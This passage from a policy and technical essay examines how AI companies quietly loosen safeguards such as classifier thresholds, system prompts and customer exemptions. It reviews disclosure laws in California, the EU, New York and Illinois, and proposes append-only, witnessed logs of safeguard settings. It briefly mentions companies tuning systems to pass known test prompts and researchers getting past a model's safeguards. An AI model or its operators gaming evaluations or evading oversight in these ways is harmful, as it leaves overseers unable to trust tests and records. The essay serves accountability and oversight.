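| Component | The company modifies a part such as the system prompt, a classifier or the routing of requests | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

The hypothetical company's new threshold would probably set off the capability trigger, since refusals of harmful prompts fall by 15 points. A series of two-point steps might not, unless the rule compares each version with the last one the company fully evaluated. The component trigger is better suited to small steps because it applies whenever the company modifies a classifier, whatever the measured effect.

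Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations, and they expect companies to resist the cost. They also warn that a company might tune its system to pass a known set of prompts while its behaviour changes on others. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified testers secret ones. Secret prompts seem better for tracking a threshold, because changing the set every round removes the fixed baseline needed to compare results. A tester could keep the main set private and publish its hash, so others can later confirm the prompts never changed.

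The component trigger is weak in a different way because it relies on the company to report its own changes. If the company fails to report a small change, outside tests will usually miss it. Disclosing that a classifier has changed is also of limited use unless the company discloses the effects. For a retuned classifier, the company should report the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless ones blocked, before and after the change, using the same test set and the same definition of a harmful request.

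## Laws that require companies to announce changes

Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure triggers are only proposals. The laws now in force mainly cover safety frameworks, so a company usually has to announce when it rewrites its framework, but it often doesn't have to tell anyone when it raises a threshold or exempts a customer.

### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help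 with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether the rule applies. It is also unclear whether the company must justify each change or can give one reason for a whole rewrite. A few general paragraphs might well be enough, but Zhu found that in the revisions companies did explain, they failed to clearly announce 64% of the material changes.

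Only the state attorney general can enforce the rule, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and trivial for the leading developers. The embarrassment of a lawsuit about safety is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty. Suppose a framework promises that a classifier will block at least 95% of test requests about biological weapons. An engineer who raises the threshold until it blocks only 80% puts the company in breach, even though SB 53 doesn't require anyone to announce a new threshold. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These provisions are weaker when the framework is vague.

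SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include unauthorized changes to a model's weights that cause death or injury. An employee who uses valid access to loosen a filter has not caused a reportable incident unless a catastrophe follows.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those that provide the most advanced models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written by independent experts, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it by other means. For signatories, following the Code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance.

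The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that omits a changelog isn't automatically fined, but it has weaker evidence that it complied.

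Signatories must include a changelog with every update to their framework, even an immaterial one, describing how and why they updated it and giving a version number and date. They must also give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the update. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The AI Office therefore gets advance notice if a company approves an update a month before it takes effect, but may learn of an update that takes effect on approval a week later.

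The public may see much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. California's rule is better in this respect because it requires companies to post the revised framework itself on a public website.

Besides the framework, the Code requires a signatory to prepare a Model Report for the AI Office before releasing a model. The report describes the safeguards, lists topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and includes the system prompt. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the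 change on the market.

This forces a company to think before it loosens a safeguard, but not necessarily to tell anyone beforehand. The AI Office normally receives an updated report within five business days after the report is confirmed. The company may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

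New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets a new state office write further rules, including one that would require companies to send it their frameworks. Under such a rule, New York's officials would receive each revision directly instead of having to find it on a company's website.

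Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state went further than California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted text, starts the audits in 2028 and contains the same 30-day rule. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports any material failure to comply. An auditor could therefore question a company's decision that a change was immaterial, or find that a new threshold violated the framework. But with only one audit a year, the auditor might not discover the problem until many months after the change.

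No federal law has displaced these state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some of those laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

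Congress may yet pass a law that requires companies to announce changes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That wording might prevent states from adding stricter rules about framework changes. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but she had not released her proposal's full text by the end of the month.

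### Five changes under the rules

The table applies the Californian and European rules to five kinds of change. New York's rules and those in the engrossed Illinois bill lead to the same results as California's. Neither SB 53 nor the Code has a specific rule for classifier thresholds or customer exemptions, so those entries in particular depend on interpretation.

| Change | SB 53 | EU Code, for signatories |
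|---|---|---|
| Framework revision | Depends on "material". If it is, the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | Clearly applies. Changelog, and unredacted text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Usage policy edit | Outside, unless it accompanies a new or substantially modified model | Depends on whether it materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable |
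| System prompt edit | Outside, unless the company treats the result as a substantially modified model | Same test. The prompt itself is in the Model Report |
| New classifier threshold | Outside, unless the company treats the result as a substantially modified model | Same test |
| Customer exemption | Outside | Same test if it loosens a filter. Probably outside if it only waives a written rule |

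SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the report must include any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare" from its usage policy would not have required such a report, and the next report would have listed the rules in force without mentioning that the ban had been removed. A private exemption would never appear in a report because it isn't generally applicable.

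Companies have a lot of discretion over what counts as "substantially modified." Under SB 53, each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report. A company could also argue that a system prompt or a separate classifier isn't part of the model.

That argument is weaker in Europe, because the Code's glossary treats versions with different safety mitigations as versions of the same model, and the Model Report must describe how the versions on the market differ. These include looser tiers, such as those for security researchers, and perhaps a single account with its filter off. Under this definition, raising a biology threshold would count as a deliberate change to the model. But a company that raises the threshold in small steps could judge each step too minor to undermine its case, and an outside tester could also miss each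 one.

Disclosure laws are even harder to apply to exemptions for the US government. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

### Notice before a change and notice in confidence

SB 53 lets a company change its framework before explaining the change. The company could drop a commitment on 1 March, release a model under the looser framework on 10 March and publish the new text on 31 March without missing a deadline. An attentive reader might find a hint of the change in the transparency report released with the model, but would not yet have the new framework to compare with the old one. By the end of the month, customers may have built the model into their products, and critics would be asking the company to withdraw the model rather than delay its release.

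Advance notice lets people object while a company can still easily change course. Anthropic gave customers five weeks' notice of its rewritten usage policy, although none of these laws required it. But a mandatory notice period would also delay changes that tighten safeguards. When researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, making Anthropic wait a month before deploying a tighter classifier would have been unreasonable. A sensible rule would require advance notice only of changes that loosen a safeguard, with an exception for emergencies. Companies would then be tempted to describe a loosening as a clarification, so someone outside the company would need to be able to check what had changed.

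Other changes are never suitable for publication, such as the details of what a classifier no longer blocks or an intelligence agency's exemption. Companies can give this information to a regulator in confidence, as signatories do when they send the AI Office unredacted frameworks.

California relies more on the companies. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require them to send it to the state. Large developers do send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Outsiders can't test internal models, but a summary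 might reveal that a model's safeguards were weakened if the company's assessment covered the change.

The public can't tell whether an official read a confidential notice or did anything about it. The official also needs to know what to ask for. The Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their safeguards for at least ten years and to track key risk decisions. The AI Office can request these records, which helps if it already suspects that a threshold has moved. National security laws may force a company to redact its Model Report, so even the AI Office might not learn about an exemption for a military customer.

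### Which employees can safely report a change

If a company wrongly decides that a change is immaterial, its own staff may be the only people in a position to object. The California Legislature protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

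- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include the duty to comply with its own framework.

Covered employees are protected when they report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. The protections don't extend to giving documents to a reporter, which is how the public learned of Meta's chatbot standards.

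A safety engineer who reports that a new biology threshold breaks the company's framework is probably well protected. An account manager who knows about a questionable exemption, or a product engineer who edits prompts, probably isn't a covered employee. SB 53 doesn't affect their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53 itself. But they would still need a violation to report, and a vague framework makes one harder to show, both for them and for the attorney general.

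The special protections would not cover most of the documented cases. Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk did not threaten 50 lives, and Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children did not create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Even an employee who believed that looser self-harm rules would lead to many suicides would struggle to show a risk of more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

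Covered employees get fairly strong protection. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give each employee who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except for anyone the employee accuses. The board can therefore hear about a weakened safeguard without depending on the chief executive. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to retaliation such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

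The engrossed Illinois bill has much the same protections, while New York's act has no equivalent section. The European Commission's Code includes a ban on retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. The ban would cover more people than California's rule, but the Code lists it only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

### A duty to list every material change

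Zhu's remedy for silent changes is to make companies list each material change to a framework and its direction. California's "justification" and the EU's "how and why" don't clearly require this. An entry for Anthropic's July 2026 change to staff access might look like this:

| Commitment | Before | After | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to unredacted risk reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest | Looser | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

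A reader can understand this entry in a few seconds and check it against the two texts in a few minutes. The entry also commits the company to a description of the change. If the company labelled the change a clarification, critics could cite that label, and if the change affected catastrophic risk, California's attorney general might argue that the label was misleading.

A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to keep a changelog, though companies will object to the cost. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and at 15 minutes each, the entries would take about 21 hours to write. Lawyers would want to check every label, which could cost several times as much. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that figure depends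 on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so it is little evidence of what a changelog would cost.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument in Keith's report, that inconsistent state rules particularly burden smaller businesses. But for framework changes, the three states use nearly the same wording and exempt smaller developers, so one list could serve all three states.

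A more worrying drawback is that companies may promise less. If a company makes a precise commitment, it may later have to list a change to it as "looser", so a cautious lawyer will suggest leaving the commitment out. SB 53 limits this a little by naming ten subjects that a framework must address, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" them. A duty to list changes would therefore work better alongside minimum standards for what companies must promise in their frameworks.

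Companies can reasonably withhold some details for security reasons. An entry stating that a company has stopped monitoring a certain kind of traffic would help an attacker. The company could instead publish "one security control, looser, details withheld" and send the full entry to a regulator. Outsiders would at least know how many controls the company had loosened and could ask the regulator whether it had examined them.

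Readers can also miss the important change in a complete list. OpenAI disclosed its clause about competitors in item 11 of 12, and few people would reach item 60 of 86. Putting the looser commitments in a separate list at the top would help. A company might still place one serious loosening among 30 trivial ones, and if the law required it to rank them by importance, it would probably choose a flattering order. The engrossed Illinois bill requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and using the same format for changes would let watchdogs sort the entries themselves. Some labels would remain debatable, because a commitment can become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Those entries should show both directions, so that the company doesn't decide which one counts.

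## Append-only public records of changes

A law that requires companies to list their changes relies on them to list every change and not alter the list later. Software engineers already log changes automatically, and cryptographers have designed records that even the people who run them can't secretly rewrite. A company can prove that a setting changed without publishing the setting, so these records could cover thresholds and exemptions, which the disclosure laws mostly leave out.

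### What a commit history proves

Most software companies keep their code, and often their settings, in a version control system, usually Git. When an engineer saves a change, Git creates a commit, which records the new state of the files, the author's name, the time and a short message. If the engineer raises a biology threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, a colleague can look up both numbers years later. These records are good evidence about honest mistakes, and keeping them takes almost no extra work because engineers already use Git.

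Git also offers some protection against tampering. Each commit's identifier is a hash of its contents and the previous commit's identifier. Altering an old commit therefore changes the identifiers of all later commits, and anyone who kept a copy of the old history can see the difference. But whoever administers the repository can replace the whole history with a rewritten one, and people who download it afterwards see only that version. The name and time on a commit are also unverified text from the author's computer unless the company requires digital signatures, a requirement an administrator may be able to switch off.

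An engineer can also load a different file onto the servers without changing the commit history, and xAI's live prompt has differed from its published one. An append-only log guards against rewriting the history, but confirming that the servers run the recorded file requires further checks, which Apple has built for its own AI service.

### How an append-only log works

The best-known append-only logs are for web certificates. Organizations called certification authorities issue these certificates, which are files that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any that it didn't order. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) stress that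 the logs let the people affected by a bad certificate detect it, but don't prevent it from being issued. They add that the same method would work for any kind of data.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which hashes are combined in pairs until a single root hash is left. For one entry, and for a longer list that the log splits into a left and a right part, the definitions are:

- hash of one entry = HASH(0, entry)
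- hash of a list = HASH(1, hash of left part, hash of right part)

The left part contains the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of entries. The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a combined hash as an entry. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
      g       h     i     j
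     / \     / \   / \    |
    a   b   c   d e   f   |
    |   |   |   | |   |   |
    1   2   3   4 5   6   7
```

Suppose the log's operator wants to prove to a reader that entry 4 is in the log. The reader already has the entry and the root, so the operator sends only c, g and l. The reader hashes entry 4 to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l. If the result equals the root, entry 4 is in the log. The operator sends one hash for each step up the tree, so a proof takes ten hashes for a log with 1,024 entries (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and 20 for a log with about a million.

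A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a reader saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. The operator sends l, and the reader combines it with the saved k and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 since then, the new tree would contain a different value in place of k, and the comparison would fail. To hide the change, the operator would have to find a false l that produces the new root when combined with the saved k, which is not feasible with a secure hash function.

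The proof is slightly longer when the old log didn't fill a complete branch. A reader who saved the root at three entries needs c, d, g and l, using c and g to rebuild the old root and then adding d and l to reach the new one. A consistency proof has at most one more hash than the tree's height, so 11 hashes are enough for 1,024 entries. A reader only has to save one short root hash to detect changes to past entries, whereas checking a Git history requires downloading it.

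### Why the log needs witnesses

These proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs. An AI company could show its auditor a log without the raised threshold and give its servers one that includes it. Each log would pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that one therefore has to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses are outside organizations that reduce the need for this trust. The operator sends each witness the latest root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the root is consistent with those it signed before. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures. Witnessing takes little work because a witness has to keep only the last root it signed for each log. Witnesses don't examine the entries, so a witness to a log of device software couldn't tell whether the software was legitimate,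 as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains.

The number of required signatures matters, and so does who the witnesses are. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* demonstrates a log whose readers require signatures from two of three witnesses, one of which belongs to the log's operator. A dishonest operator could use its own witness to sign two conflicting logs and get a different outside witness to sign each. Both outside witnesses could be honest, because neither would have seen the other log. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this, but the log would then stop whenever one witness went offline.

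If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, readers can accept two conflicting logs only if at least 2q − n witnesses dishonestly sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, that takes three dishonest witnesses, and the log still works if one witness is offline. An AI company should therefore have no witness of its own among the five. Having many separate machines also doesn't guarantee that the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev describes 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, but says that a single team, Google's TrustFabric, is behind the network.

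### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It is designed so that nobody at Apple can read or keep a user's data. Apple faced much the same problem as someone who wants to detect a weakened safeguard. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that a new version of an ordinary AI service might start storing sensitive data, and researchers would have no way to notice.

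Apple therefore records a measurement, which is a hash, of all the code that runs on these servers in an append-only log. A user's device consults the log before it sends anything:

1. The device receives a list of available servers from a system that doesn't know who the user is.
2. It checks each server's certificate, which shows that the hardware is genuine, and its attestation, a signed statement of which software the server is running.
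3. It compares the measurements in the attestation with the releases in the log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

If an Apple engineer started a server with software that wasn't in the public log, no user's device would send it a request. This is a much stronger safeguard than a log that people check afterwards, because an unlogged change has no effect.

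Apple also lets outsiders examine the software. Researchers can download each release, compare it with the log and run it on a Mac in a virtual research environment. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools and documentation for this work. Apple has published the source code of some components, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws. But Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it. A bad release could be in use for most of that time before researchers could study it, although they would know from the log that it existed.

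The log would cover a safety filter built into a release, since editing the filter would change the measurement, but it might not cover a threshold that the server loads separately. Apple describes protections for code and model files but doesn't mention system prompts, usage rules or exemptions. According to a copy of the contents list captured by ConductAtlas, Apple's security guide has an appendix on services that use "configuration that you can update at runtime". At least some settings can therefore change without a new release, and the list doesn't show whether the log records them. A log of server code would also exclude anything that the phone's software adds to a prompt.

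The log also does not limit what Apple's management may approve. Apple signs its own releases, and devices accept any release it has signed and logged. If Apple shipped a weaker filter, researchers might find it by taking the software apart, but users' devices would keep sending requests.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) confirmed for Google Cloud. The new servers use Nvidia chips, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware used. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest supplier couldn't fake it. But Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers were still running alongside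 Google's, and that an updated security guide was due later in the year. At launch, outsiders could therefore check less on the Google servers than on Apple's.

Other AI companies could build something similar. According to InfoQ, Google is previewing rentable machines with the same kind of protected Nvidia chips, and the security firm DigiCert provides independent attestation. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found between a test and a served model, and no other company in their study offers an equivalent. They describe no hardware check like Apple's, so customers presumably still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

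### A hypothetical log of safeguard settings

No AI company is known to run a log like the one below, which combines Apple's and Valsorda's methods. In this invented design, every entry covers the complete system prompt, threshold file and exemption table in force for one product. A company that changes any of them adds an entry:

| Part of entry 412 | What the public sees | What the auditor can open |
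|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2027, 14:05 UTC | The same |
| System prompt | The same hash as in entry 411 | The full text |
| Threshold file | A new hash | Biology threshold raised from 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Exemption table | The same hash as in entry 411 | Customers, waived rules and expiry dates |
| Approvers | Two job titles with digital signatures | Names and the written reason |

The public can see that the thresholds changed while the prompt and exemptions didn't. The auditor receives the three files, hashes them and compares the results with the log entry, so the company can't show the auditor a stricter file than the one it logged.

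An ordinary hash wouldn't keep a threshold secret. If a file contains only one number between 0.00 and 1.00, an attacker could hash all 101 possibilities and see which matches. The company therefore adds a long random string to each file before hashing it and gives the string only to the auditor. It keeps the same string until the file changes, because otherwise every hash would change with each entry and readers couldn't tell which file had changed.

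The company also has to store the files safely before it logs them because, as Valsorda explains about his own log, a lost original looks the same as one the operator refuses to hand over. An auditor of an AI company should treat lost and withheld files the same way or, better, receive an encrypted copy of each file when the company creates the log entry.

Before a server loads new settings, it checks that their hashes are in the log and that four of the five witnesses have signed the root. If either check fails, it keeps the old settings. The server should require proof that the entry is already in the log. Certificate logs issue signed promises to add an entry later, and Apple allows the logs it accepts up to 24 hours to do so, which would be a long time for a change to a biological weapons filter to go unrecorded.

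The server should accept only the newest entry in a log that witnesses signed within the past hour, so that going back to old settings requires a new entry. If the server accepted any settings proven to be in the log, somebody could loosen the filter without creating an entry. For example, if the threshold was 0.95 last year and the company has since lowered it to 0.80, somebody could reload last year's file and prove that it is in the log.

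The company writes the server's software, so it could also remove the check. Apple addresses this by having the user's device verify the server, and large customers of an AI company could run software that does the same. This is harder for people who use a chatbot in a browser, because the company also supplies the web page that would do the checking.

### A leader who orders the change

Suppose the chief executive wants the biology threshold raised, two senior managers approve it, and an engineer adds entry 412 to the log. Every signature is valid and the servers load the new file. The log is not meant to prevent such a change.

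The public record still limits what the chief executive can do. Raising the threshold on Friday and lowering it again on Monday leaves two permanent entries. Nobody can backdate the change or later blame it on a junior employee who didn't sign it. The two managers know this when they sign, and one of them may ask for a better reason. If a court or regulator demands the files three years later, it can also use the record to check whether it received the right ones.

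But the public entry doesn't show whether the threshold went up or down. The auditor can see the numbers, but would still have to test the system to learn whether the safeguard is weaker, because a retrained classifier may give the same requests higher scores.

The chief executive could also weaken safeguards without changing the three logged files. The company could retrain the classifier to give lower scores, send some requests to a less guarded model, or waive a written rule in a contract. Adding hashes of the classifier and the routing rules to each entry would reveal the first two changes. The log still wouldn't show the contract waiver or a decision to stop warning customers who break the usage policy. The company might also run a model for its own staff on servers that don't use the log.

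A log is useful only if people read it, and even those with a strong interest in it can miss things. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of Cloudflare's best-known internet addresses, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare, which specializes in internet security, overlooked them for about a year and a half. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the company heard about them from outsiders around the start of September 2025. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) made the problem public on 3 September, when three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them.

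Safeguard logs would be harder to monitor than certificate logs. Cloudflare knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognize a wrong one immediately. No outsider knows which threshold an AI company should use, and the people endangered by a weaker filter have no particular reason to watch the log. The design therefore depends on an auditor with the time to read the entries, the skill to judge them, and the right to raise an alarm. If the chief executive can dismiss the auditor, the log will still preserve good evidence, but nobody will use it.

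### Emergencies, secrets and workload

Logging would hardly delay an urgent fix. In Valsorda's demonstration, collecting the witnesses' signatures adds less than a second. Finding a second approver at three in the morning takes much longer, so when a faulty classifier is blocking every customer, the company could let one engineer sign an entry marked as an emergency. The new settings would expire after 24 hours unless another person approved them. Without the expiry, marking changes as emergencies would become the usual way to avoid review.

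The opposite emergency is an attack that happens while the log or its witnesses are unavailable. A server that accepts only logged settings couldn't then tighten its filters. The company could prepare by logging a very strict set of settings in advance and allowing servers to switch to it at any time. Switching would disrupt service for customers, but nobody could use the exception to loosen safeguards.

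Even if the contents of entries are hidden, their timing reveals information. An attacker who sees the threshold file change an hour after a successful attack can guess that the company has noticed, and might start probing for the new limit. Publishing entries a day late would help, provided that the auditor and witnesses still receive them immediately. The exemption table is also sensitive for intelligence agencies, which may object to any auditor opening it. Even if they accept an auditor with a security clearance, the public would have to trust that auditor's account of what the table contains.

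Entries are permanent, so the company shouldn't put a customer's or employee's name in one. It can store names in the hashed files instead. If it later has to delete someone's data, it can destroy the file and the random string, and no one can learn anything from the hash left in the log. Destroying them also destroys evidence, so the company shouldn't be able to do it without the auditor's agreement.

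The software takes relatively little work. Valsorda added his log to an existing service with fewer than 500 lines of code, but that service was small. An AI company that tests several prompts at once or introduces settings region by region would need a separate series of entries for each version. A bug could also make a server reject its own settings and cause an outage. It would be sensible to have the check only issue warnings for a few months before letting it block changes.

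Reading the log takes more work than proving that an entry is in it. At a hypothetical 40 changes a day, the company would add 14,600 entries a year. Proving that one of them is in the log would take 14 hashes, usually 32 bytes each, for a total of 448 bytes. But if the auditor spent ten minutes on each entry, reading a year's entries would take over 2,400 hours, more than one full-time job. Software could pick out every raised threshold and every new exemption, leaving the auditor to read mainly the changes to prompts.

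A company could get much of the benefit without a Merkle tree or witnesses by sending each commit to an outside auditor as soon as an engineer makes it. The auditor would then have a copy that the company couldn't rewrite. The full design becomes worthwhile when several auditors or governments need to know that they are all seeing the same record, or when servers must reject unrecorded settings. For a company that doesn't currently show its settings to any outsider, the simpler version would be the better place to start.
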